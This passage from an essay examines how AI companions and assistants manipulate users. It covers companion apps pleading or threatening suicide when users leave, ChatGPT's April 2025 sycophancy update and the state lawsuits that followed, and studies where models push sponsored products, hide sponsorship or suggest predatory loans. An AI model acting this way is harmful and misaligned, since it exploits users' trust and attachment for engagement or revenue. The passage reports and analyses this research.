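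The researchers also asked participants about four feelings that might explain why they stayed. Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages under every tactic but not the extra time, probably because annoyed people wrote something short and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and more than four in ten were polite. One participant, after Jessie grabbed them by the arm, suggested talking again after eight that evening.

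Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. It raised people's curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but did not change their enjoyment.

People rated all five lines as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The needy plea and the grabbed arm also made them more inclined to quit, criticise the app to others and hold the company legally liable. "One more thing" had none of these effects, although it kept people longest. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. But his participants rated it as manipulative when they read it on a page, so it may be harder to notice during a conversation. In a 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, De Freitas added that suspecting manipulation weakens the effect of curiosity. The tactic therefore fails Baier's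 test, since the company relies on curiosity that would weaken if users saw what it was doing. The grabbed arm is closer to open pressure than hidden influence.

### Whether staying longer was bad for them

Staying 82 seconds longer does little harm. If the experimental results held for the five apps, users would stay about fifteen seconds longer per goodbye on average, or roughly an hour and a half a year for someone who says goodbye every night. De Freitas has also found that companion apps can reduce loneliness, so some people may benefit from talking longer.

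De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics keep people in conversations through psychological pressure rather than enjoyment. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the participants said goodbye on the researchers' instructions and may not have decided to leave. The researchers measured enjoyment by asking whether people had expected the rest of the conversation to be fun, and someone who expected little may still have enjoyed it. But most of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and it is hard to see how having to repeat it benefited them.

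The experiments also involved people who had only just met the chatbot. According to Harvard's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), an earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. The researchers acknowledge that guilt may affect such users much more than it affected the participants. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that chatbots which simulate investment in a relationship can exploit attachment and guilt to keep people using them.

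There is some evidence of harm among attached users, though it doesn't show that manipulative goodbyes caused it. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found emotional attachment or dependency in 4,432 posts about Character.ai, about a fifth of the posts it examined. One user described an addiction and was catching up on missed work under "an unhealthy amount of stress". People who post about such problems may not be typical users.

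### Attachment as a way to keep users

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen young adults who had dated an AI companion, and most of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. Another had to keep reassuring her companion in the mornings that she loved it. A third tried to break up with a possessive character, which replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

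These users knew they were talking to a machine. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users mistake a chatbot for a person, so she thinks laws requiring chatbots to remind people that they are machines don't address the problem.

Chen and Hiniker call such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface features that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in ways that benefit the product rather than themselves. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven: drawing users into arguments, isolating them from other people, faking intimacy, endlessly coaxing them to continue, asking them for care, validating them too much, and making them doubt their own judgment. In one example, a user worries about a nine o'clock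 curfew and the romantic companion answers that "just a few more minutes won't hurt". The two papers appear to draw on some of the same interviews, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Some of the sixteen interviewees had also posted publicly about their relationships, and all of them chose which chats to share.

Ending nearly every message with a question is harder to condemn than some of the other patterns. Both papers object to it, but *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of GPT-4.1, Character.ai and Replika, treats follow-up questions as useful to people in distress, because they can help someone work through a problem instead of brooding on it. It raises the concern that the chatbots asked too few. Joan's assistant might therefore help her by asking about her son at three in the afternoon, but the same question at two minutes to eleven keeps her from going to bed.

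Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, provide a partial check on the farewell study. In November 2025 they told companions on Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi replied, "Wait, please don't go!" Linky and Replika asked for a reason. HiWaifu's character made a mildly reproachful remark and walked away, while Paradot sent only a picture of a blank face. The test used one message per app, and deleting an app is a bigger step than logging off for the night, so it can't confirm the percentages. It does suggest that the behaviour extends beyond the apps in the original audit.

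### What the companies intended

This doesn't prove that anyone at these companies decided to make users feel guilty about leaving. De Freitas and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the replies come from developers' instructions or from how they trained the models, and whether the designers know how common they are. A model might also have learned such lines from romantic fiction. Users write many of Character.ai's characters, including the one that threatened suicide, which was based on a mentally ill character in a book. The researchers think a company's aims shape its app's behaviour, and they cite Flourish, which didn't press users to stay, as support. One app is weak evidence for that, but it shows that a company can offer a chatbot without this behaviour.

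Other features are harder to explain as accidents. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said that when her AI boyfriend argued with her and blocked her, she used up her free messages trying to win him back and then had to pay for more. The model may have started the argument by chance, but the app's developer set the message limit and the price. Rauh and colleagues found that three of the five apps they studied rank the user's relationship with a character in levels that can unlock more "intimacy". On Replika, the companion appears behind the subscription screen and responds warmly when the user buys things for it. These are deliberate choices that make money from users' attachment, although the researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a feature was manipulative or ordinary marketing.

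Whether developers intended the pleading also matters less once they know about it. The farewell study came out in August 2025 and named the apps. If a company knows that its app pleads with users who try to leave, and the company earns money when they stay and does nothing about it, it can no longer call the pleading an accident. A fix is easy to describe. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recommends that chatbots for teenagers never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves.

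### The complaint against Replika

In January 2025, before the farewell study appeared, three organisations filed a complaint about Replika's maker, Luka, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, they accused Luka of deceptive marketing, including faked testimonials, and of using manipulative tactics to sell upgrades. They also alleged that Replika's design took advantage of users' vulnerabilities. The complaint does not establish that these allegations are true. Four months later, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million for poor age checks and its handling of personal data, not for the practices alleged in the complaint. In September 2025, the FTC opened a broader inquiry into companion chatbots, cited in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025).

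If Luka faked testimonials, that would be ordinary deception. The allegation about design is harder to prove, because the organisations would have to show that particular features used users' attachment against them. Rauh and colleagues later recorded 26 cases of unclear, missing, delayed, false or misleading information in Replika, more than in any of the other four apps they studied. Most of what they describe concerns prices, subscriptions and exaggerated claims about what the companion can do.

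The FTC has already dealt with a company that used romance to sell subscriptions. Chen and Hiniker recount that Match Group, which runs dating services, sold subscriptions by sending people teasers suggesting that somebody liked them. The case ended in a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and easier cancellation. Match's customers could complain that the admirer didn't exist, but most Replika users know that their companion is software. A regulator that objected to "I need you" would therefore probably have to explain what is wrong with the plea even when users don't believe it.

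## ChatGPT's flattering answers and the lawsuits by US states

A general assistant can keep people coming back by agreeing with them, which is less obvious than the way companion apps plead with people who try to leave. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them more than the facts support. Suppose Joan asks her assistant whether she should sell the house to pay off her son's debts. It replies that the plan is generous and brave, and that she clearly knows her own mind. She likes the answer, but it may be poor advice, and she won't find that out for a year or more.

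In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users much worse, and began withdrawing it four days later. By November 2026 at least ten US states had sued the company, and several accuse it of winning people's trust through agreeableness and then abusing that trust.

### How approval turns into flattery

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and the developer then trains it on examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. Over many rounds, the model writes answers to prompts, and the developer scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

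The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. Some of these signals come from people, who compare answers or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, so developers often train a second model to predict which answers people would approve of and use its predictions as a score.

Approval is a good guide to an answer's quality when people can check the answer. If a piece of code crashes, the user presses thumbs-down. Approval is a worse guide for Joan's question, because she reacts within seconds, before she could know whether the advice was sound, and because the reply is about her own character. If people in her position prefer praise even slightly more often than not, training will push the model towards praise, whether or not anyone intends it.

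The developer also decides how much each signal counts. Imagine that it scores a frank reply and a flattering reply to Joan out of ten, once for quality and once for predicted approval. (The numbers are invented.)

| Reply | Quality | Predicted approval | Total if quality counts for 80% | Total if each counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

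Training favours the frank reply under the first weighting and the flattering one under the second, even though the replies themselves are the same. A developer that moved from the first to the second might think it was only listening more closely to its users.

### The update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI later retired. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory sometimes made the flattery worse too, though the company had no evidence that it generally did.

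OpenAI began releasing the updated model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

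OpenAI had some warning before the release. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model had said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and the company had no release test for it, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The automatic tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

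The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. If users' approval pushes a model towards flattery, the flattery will look like a success in a test that measures their approval. OpenAI came close to admitting this in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), where it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

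Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics were good, and to give testers' impressions more weight. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to announce even small changes along with their known faults. It hadn't announced the April update properly because it expected people to notice little difference. Someone in Joan's position would have found her adviser suddenly more enthusiastic about her plans, with no way of knowing that the update was the cause.

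This account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake. Still, the company volunteered that it had overridden its testers, which a purely defensive account would have left out. It also wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year before.

### What flattery does to judgment and trust

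Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models flatter people and how the flattery affects them. They gave 11 models thousands of messages in which people described something they had done or might do. The models endorsed the action 49 per cent more often than humans did. Two thousand of the messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of these cases.

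The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the person had done and the other disapproved. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right, and they were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people only imagined a dilemma and read a single reply. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Three quarters of those whose chatbot had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those whose chatbot had agreed with them.

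The flattered participants also trusted the chatbot more, rating its competence and integrity roughly 6 to 9 per cent higher, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it. Many called it "objective" or "fair", though it was only echoing them. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery swayed them just as much. So reminding Joan that she is talking to a machine would probably not protect her from its flattery.

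Both versions of the chatbot took a side, however. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. They also didn't include a group that received no advice, so their experiments can't show whether a flattering chatbot leaves people worse off than thinking it over alone.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each complete ten of thirty decision tasks, such as dividing up an investment portfolio, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chat, after a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot was biased, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it.

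The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. If biased advice drove people to extremes, they should have moved further apart. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Extra sycophancy weakened the convergence but did not push people further apart than they would have been without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that AI advice would drive people apart.

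Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery, discount it, and use the information that remains. In line with this, participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others. The result doesn't refute Cheng and colleagues. A quarrel with a sister is more likely to hurt someone's pride than dividing a portfolio is, and the ordinary chatbot in these tasks still mentioned plenty of arguments against the user's leaning. The sycophantic replies in Cheng's experiments were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Flattery may do the most harm when the answer contains nothing else, or when the user doesn't know to expect it.

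The models that Cheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, are now old. More recent evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, leaning noticeably towards what the user already thought. Newer models were no worse than older ones. The comparison covered only first replies, so it doesn't show how a model behaves towards someone who has confided in it for months.

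Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people thought the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyed it less. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) helps to reconcile these results. Its participants trusted an "objective" version of an assistant less than the standard one (an average rating of 3.73 against 4.26) and were less satisfied with it. Their ratings of the standard version did not differ significantly from those of two more sycophantic versions. People seem to dislike losing the agreement they are used to, but not to want more of it. If so, a company gains little by making its assistant more flattering than it is now, but loses users' trust and satisfaction by making it franker.

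The effects of flattery might look different over a longer period, because people who notice it can stop believing anything the assistant tells them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found complaints of lost trust in about 1.3 per cent of the online discussions it examined. One user wrote of ChatGPT, "I can't trust its evaluation." Others were grateful for the support and for a place to try out ideas without being judged.

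### What the states allege

Florida was the first state to sue. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and relies mainly on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was dangerous. The complaint describes sycophancy as a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations", which give the company training data and help it sell more expensive subscriptions. It also alleges that ChatGPT acts like a friend to encourage use and then "betrays" vulnerable adolescents who treat it as a confidant.

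The complaint's fullest example of sycophancy is the case of Allan Brooks, an adult who had never finished high school and was musing about mathematics. ChatGPT told him that he was putting into words what advanced thinkers were "only beginning to whisper". It later persuaded him that he had broken modern cryptography. It also told him that he would need a paid subscription to work out his theory fully, and he bought one. When he asked whether this was role-play, it said no. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of their exchanges and flattered him in 91 per cent. Brooks has brought his own suit, and in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), his lawyers allege that his experience "was not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of deliberate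 design.

Besides seeking money, Florida has asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, to restrict the company's use of minors' data and to rule that it breached a duty of care to consumers, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy organisation EPIC. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the Associated Press, which reported the suit in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

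On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they all allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that it then abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend". Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. Idaho's complaint, quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), blames "irreparable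 harm" on the company's "reckless behavior and ChatGPT's uniquely dangerous features and content".

The three abuses that the states list are different wrongs. Reinforcing a delusion fits the charge of abused trust best, because the person relies on the assistant's judgment and instead hears his own repeated with praise. Dangerous medical advice may come from ignorance, in which case the assistant lacked the competence people trusted it to have, but nobody exploited them. A man who gets help planning an attack has hardly been betrayed, since he received what he asked for. The people he attacks are wronged far more seriously, but not through any trust they placed in ChatGPT.

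The states also describe OpenAI as first building trust and later abusing it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, both happened at once, because the chatbot's agreement made people too sure of themselves and also made them trust it more.

OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or practical work, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. It also pointed to its reminders to take a break. These replies mostly concern teenagers and leave the complaint about flattering adults largely unanswered. We can also learn little from an average about the few who talk to ChatGPT for hours. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers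 with stronger protections. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has said that some of those protections don't work as intended.

Florida's complaint argues one side's case, and its account of sycophancy has weak points. It treats sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI introduced in 2025, whereas OpenAI describes that spring's surge in sycophancy as a fault and withdrew the update. Florida also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy, because the right answer to many users' questions is "yes". The percentages from Brooks's logs are stronger evidence, because ChatGPT was agreeing with false claims.

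The states may be able to win without proving that anyone meant ChatGPT to flatter. They are suing under consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to sell a dangerous product and lie about it, so the cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. New Mexico used this approach against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and won $942 million in penalties and other relief. OpenAI will probably argue, as Meta did, that the American constitution protects its product's output as free speech, and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis. California brought another suit in November. It also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

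### Whether a side effect can be manipulation

Florida alleges that OpenAI planned ChatGPT's flattery, while OpenAI describes it as an accident. A third possibility is that a company deliberately trains its product to be liked and unintentionally makes it flattering. Philosophers disagree about whether this would be manipulation.

Many people would say that a developer that wanted good answers and got flattering ones did not manipulate its users, because manipulation requires a purpose. On Noggle's 1996 account, to manipulate someone is to try to lead their beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks they ought to be. This developer did bad work, but it attempted nothing of the kind. The view fits how people ordinarily make the accusation. To call someone manipulative is to make a claim about their intentions, and they have a decent defence if they had no idea they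 were having this effect.

A company's intent is harder to identify when it adopts whichever methods score best on some measurement. If a newspaper editor tested several headlines on every story and always kept the one that got the most clicks, his headlines would be lurid and misleading after a year. His readers would feel manipulated even if he hadn't written any of the misleading headlines himself or read the winning ones. If he told them that he only wanted clicks, he would seem to be admitting fault rather than defending himself.

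Klenk's account explains their reaction. He sees manipulation as careless influence, in which someone wants to affect what a person thinks or does and chooses a method without caring whether it helps her see the reasons she has. The editor fits this description, and so would a developer that wanted Joan to come back and rewarded whatever pleased her, without asking whether it told her anything useful about selling a house. On Klenk's account, the developer must intend to influence her but needn't intend to trick her.

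OpenAI fits the description only in part. It also rewarded correct and helpful answers and had a written rule against sycophancy, so it was not indifferent to whether ChatGPT informed people. But although its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, OpenAI did not test for it before release, and it gave users' enthusiasm more weight than its testers' doubts. That was careless in the everyday sense. Whether it was careless in Klenk's sense depends on why OpenAI wanted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with the answer, which is a reason based on quality rather than on getting people to use ChatGPT more.

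Klenk's definition may also be too broad, since it seems to count wearing a clean shirt to a job interview and an assistant's friendly tone as manipulation. A defender of the definition could accept this, as Cohen might, but then calling the April update manipulative would do little to show that it was wrong.

The company's knowledge seems to matter more here than the choice of definition. If OpenAI's account is right, it did not understand on Friday 25 April what it had released, but by Sunday it did. From then on, leaving the flattery in place would have been a choice, as leaving the pleading in place is for a companion app maker that knows about it.

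Someone who thinks that manipulation needs a purpose can resist this step too, because people often accept side effects that they don't intend. A company that sells allergy pills may know that they cause drowsiness without intending it. One way to tell whether an effect is intended is to ask whether the company would be sorry to see it disappear. The pill maker would be glad, but a developer that keeps the flattery because it brings people back would be sorry. The flattery is then a means to the developer's end, and if the developer also knows that it misleads people, I see no good reason to excuse it even on the stricter view.

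By this test the April update looks like a mistake, because OpenAI withdrew it within days even though its early tests suggested that users liked it. The milder sycophancy that remains in current models is harder to judge. OpenAI has known of the risk since at least May 2025, when it wrote that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. That December, attorneys general from both parties wrote to OpenAI and other companies to demand better safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). A letter on the Iowa Attorney General's website warns that sycophantic and delusional outputs had harmed children, the elderly and the mentally ill, as well as people with no earlier vulnerability.

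But a company can know about a fault and fail to fix it because it is hard to fix. A model trained to disagree more may also disagree when the user is right, and an assistant that scolded Joan for a sensible plan would be no better an adviser than one that flattered her. So if models still flatter people, that doesn't show that their developers want them to.

Internal records might show whether a developer manipulated its users. If it tested a franker version, found that people used it less, and dropped it for that reason alone, records of that decision would be about the strongest evidence of manipulation possible. The lawsuits could bring such records to light if they exist. Records of engineers repeatedly trying to fix the flattery would be evidence against manipulation. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's complaint allows for both possibilities, since it calls the design "reckless"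 at best and "willful" at worst.

The charge of breach of trust depends less on intent. Joan asked for an honest opinion about her house. If the developer knows that the answer was shaped to please her, and still lets her take it as frank, it is using her trust for something she never agreed to. Legally, it would also matter whether the developer owed her a duty of loyalty. For the period before the developer knew, her better complaint is negligence, because it was offering advice it had not checked to people who had no way of checking it themselves.

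## Advertising inside AI assistants

A developer that rewards flattery is at least trying to please the user. Advertising adds a third party, who pays the developer and wants the user to buy something. Suppose Joan decides to sell the house after all and asks her assistant which estate agent to use, and one of the agents pays the developer for every client the assistant refers. She will probably trust the recommendation as much as she trusted the advice about her son.

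ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026. OpenAI says the ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers, but researchers have tested what happens when sponsorship does influence an assistant's answers.

### How the ads in ChatGPT work

OpenAI confirmed its plans to show ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, weeks after Sam Altman had paused all work on advertising, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The first ads appeared in the United States on 9 February, and advertisers had to commit at least $200,000. In May the company opened a self-service system that smaller businesses could use. OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion in ad revenue that year and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). By 21 October ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

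ChatGPT shows ads to adults on its Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not to people on more expensive plans. Free users can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company shows no ads to users it believes are under 18, and none near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

Ads usually appear as cards below the answer, labeled as sponsored. In October, OpenAI introduced a visual ad format that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). It is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with a chatbot that the business sponsors (*Reimagining advertising with AI*).

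OpenAI matches ads in ChatGPT to the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, to past chats and earlier responses to ads. Advertisers can describe the kinds of conversation in which they want their ads to appear. They see totals such as views and clicks, but not anyone's chats. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT still uses the current chat to choose ads when personalisation is off. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

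In ChatGPT, the system that chooses ads runs separately from the one that writes answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, while a language model reads the chat and suggests candidate ads. What users write therefore helps decide which ads they see, but OpenAI says the ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers. The company promises that answers "are optimized based on what's most helpful to you". The separation makes it harder for an advertiser to buy a sentence in an answer, but it doesn't determine how OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers.

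Google and Microsoft also run ads in their assistants, while the AI search company Perplexity has stopped running them, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). On Meta's platforms, some ads open a chat with a shopping agent. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT ads* reports a claim by Smartly, the firm that supplies this format, that these ads sell five times as much as Meta's basic ads. Anthropic keeps its assistant Claude free of ads and ran Super Bowl commercials that implied a contrast with OpenAI, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic sells subscriptions, so it benefits from the comparison.

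### What a commission does to a recommendation

Suppose Joan asks an AI assistant to recommend one of two estate agents. Agent A would be worth 10 to her, counting price, speed and trouble, and pays the assistant's developer nothing. Agent B would be worth 8 to her and pays the developer a commission of 3. An assistant that considers only Joan's interests recommends A. If the assistant also counts the commission, multiplied by a weight w, A still scores 10 and B scores 8 + 3w, so it recommends B when w is more than two thirds.

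At a weight of 0.6, B scores 9.8, less than A's 10, so the assistant tells Joan about A, the better agent for her. At 0.7, B scores 10.1 and the assistant tells her about B instead. That answer is just as fluent, and she can't work out the weight by reading it. The developer might argue that a weight of 1 is fair, because B creates 11 units of value in total and A only 10. But Joan gets only 8 of those 11, and she hasn't agreed to give up 2 units so that the company can gain 3.

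The closer the two options are, the less weight it takes to change the recommendation. If B were worth 9.7 to Joan, any weight above a tenth would be enough. A developer that favoured its sponsors only in close calls, where each user loses little and is least likely to notice, could still collect a lot of commission.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as assistants for a booking company that earns commission from certain airlines. The models' standing instructions suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. When a simulated customer asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a cheap one and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models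 have since replaced all three.

The researchers also varied the customer's wealth and set the commission at 1, 10 or 20 per cent. Most models gave some weight to how the expensive flight would affect the customer, but the size of the commission influenced them less consistently. Many models favoured the sponsored flight so strongly from the start that a higher commission could hardly push them further. A developer therefore doesn't need to pick a value for w, since a mild sentence in the standing instructions can have much the same effect.

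None of the models lied about the flights, but when a customer asked to book an unsponsored flight and the model brought up a sponsored one, it left out the sponsorship about 65 per cent of the time. Some models also recommended services likely to harm the customer. GPT-5.1 suggested a sponsored predatory loan in 71 per cent of trials.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on twelve models and found one simple defence for users. A short request for a table removed the preference for sponsored products, except where the product was harmful. Joan could ask for a table of estate agents, but she would first have to suspect that the assistant favoured sponsors.

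### Whether people notice

Unlike Wu and colleagues, who simulated their customers, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers' software picked a fifth of the books on offer at random to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The chatbot listed the sponsored books first, and in some cases also tried to persuade people to choose them.

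The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. The last column shows how participants responded to offers to swap their book for a dollar, once before and once after they learned which books were sponsored.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book |
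|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Listed first in the chat | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but telling the chatbot to persuade them more than doubled it. If people had picked at random, 20 per cent would have chosen a sponsored book. Only 22 per cent of the people the chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, though it still worked better than putting the sponsored books first.

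The chatbots promoted sponsored books mainly by underselling the alternatives. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the others or described them briefly and flatly. Outright false claims were rare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly argues that an answer with correct names, prices and links can still mislead people about what to buy.

The warning and labels lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They may still help, since the figures are compatible with a drop of about 12 points, and the researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one. But even a 12-point drop would leave about half of the participants choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.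 People could not learn from a label on one book why the chatbot was so lukewarm about the other four.

Learning about the sponsorship afterwards changed some people's minds. Between 30 and 39 per cent had kept their book at first, so a fall of 5 points amounts to about one in seven of them giving it up. People who had seen the labels all along gave up their books at the same rate as those who hadn't, which suggests that they had not learned from the labels what they later wanted to know. Search users barely changed their minds.

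This measures trust only indirectly, and a bad book is a small loss. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse on average than the rest. An estate agent who pays for clients might well be worse than other agents, and Joan could not replace him once the house was sold.

Many people dislike the idea of such ads before they have seen any. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, of whom 31 considered ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and only two considered them acceptable. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that its ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but gave no figures. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's users were seeing labelled cards outside the answer.

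### Which kinds of advertising breach trust

A labelled ad below an honest answer is the easiest kind of advertising to defend. Joan asks an assistant about estate agents and sees an ad for agent B below its advice. She knows that B paid for the ad and can ignore it, so the usual defence of salesmanship works fairly well.

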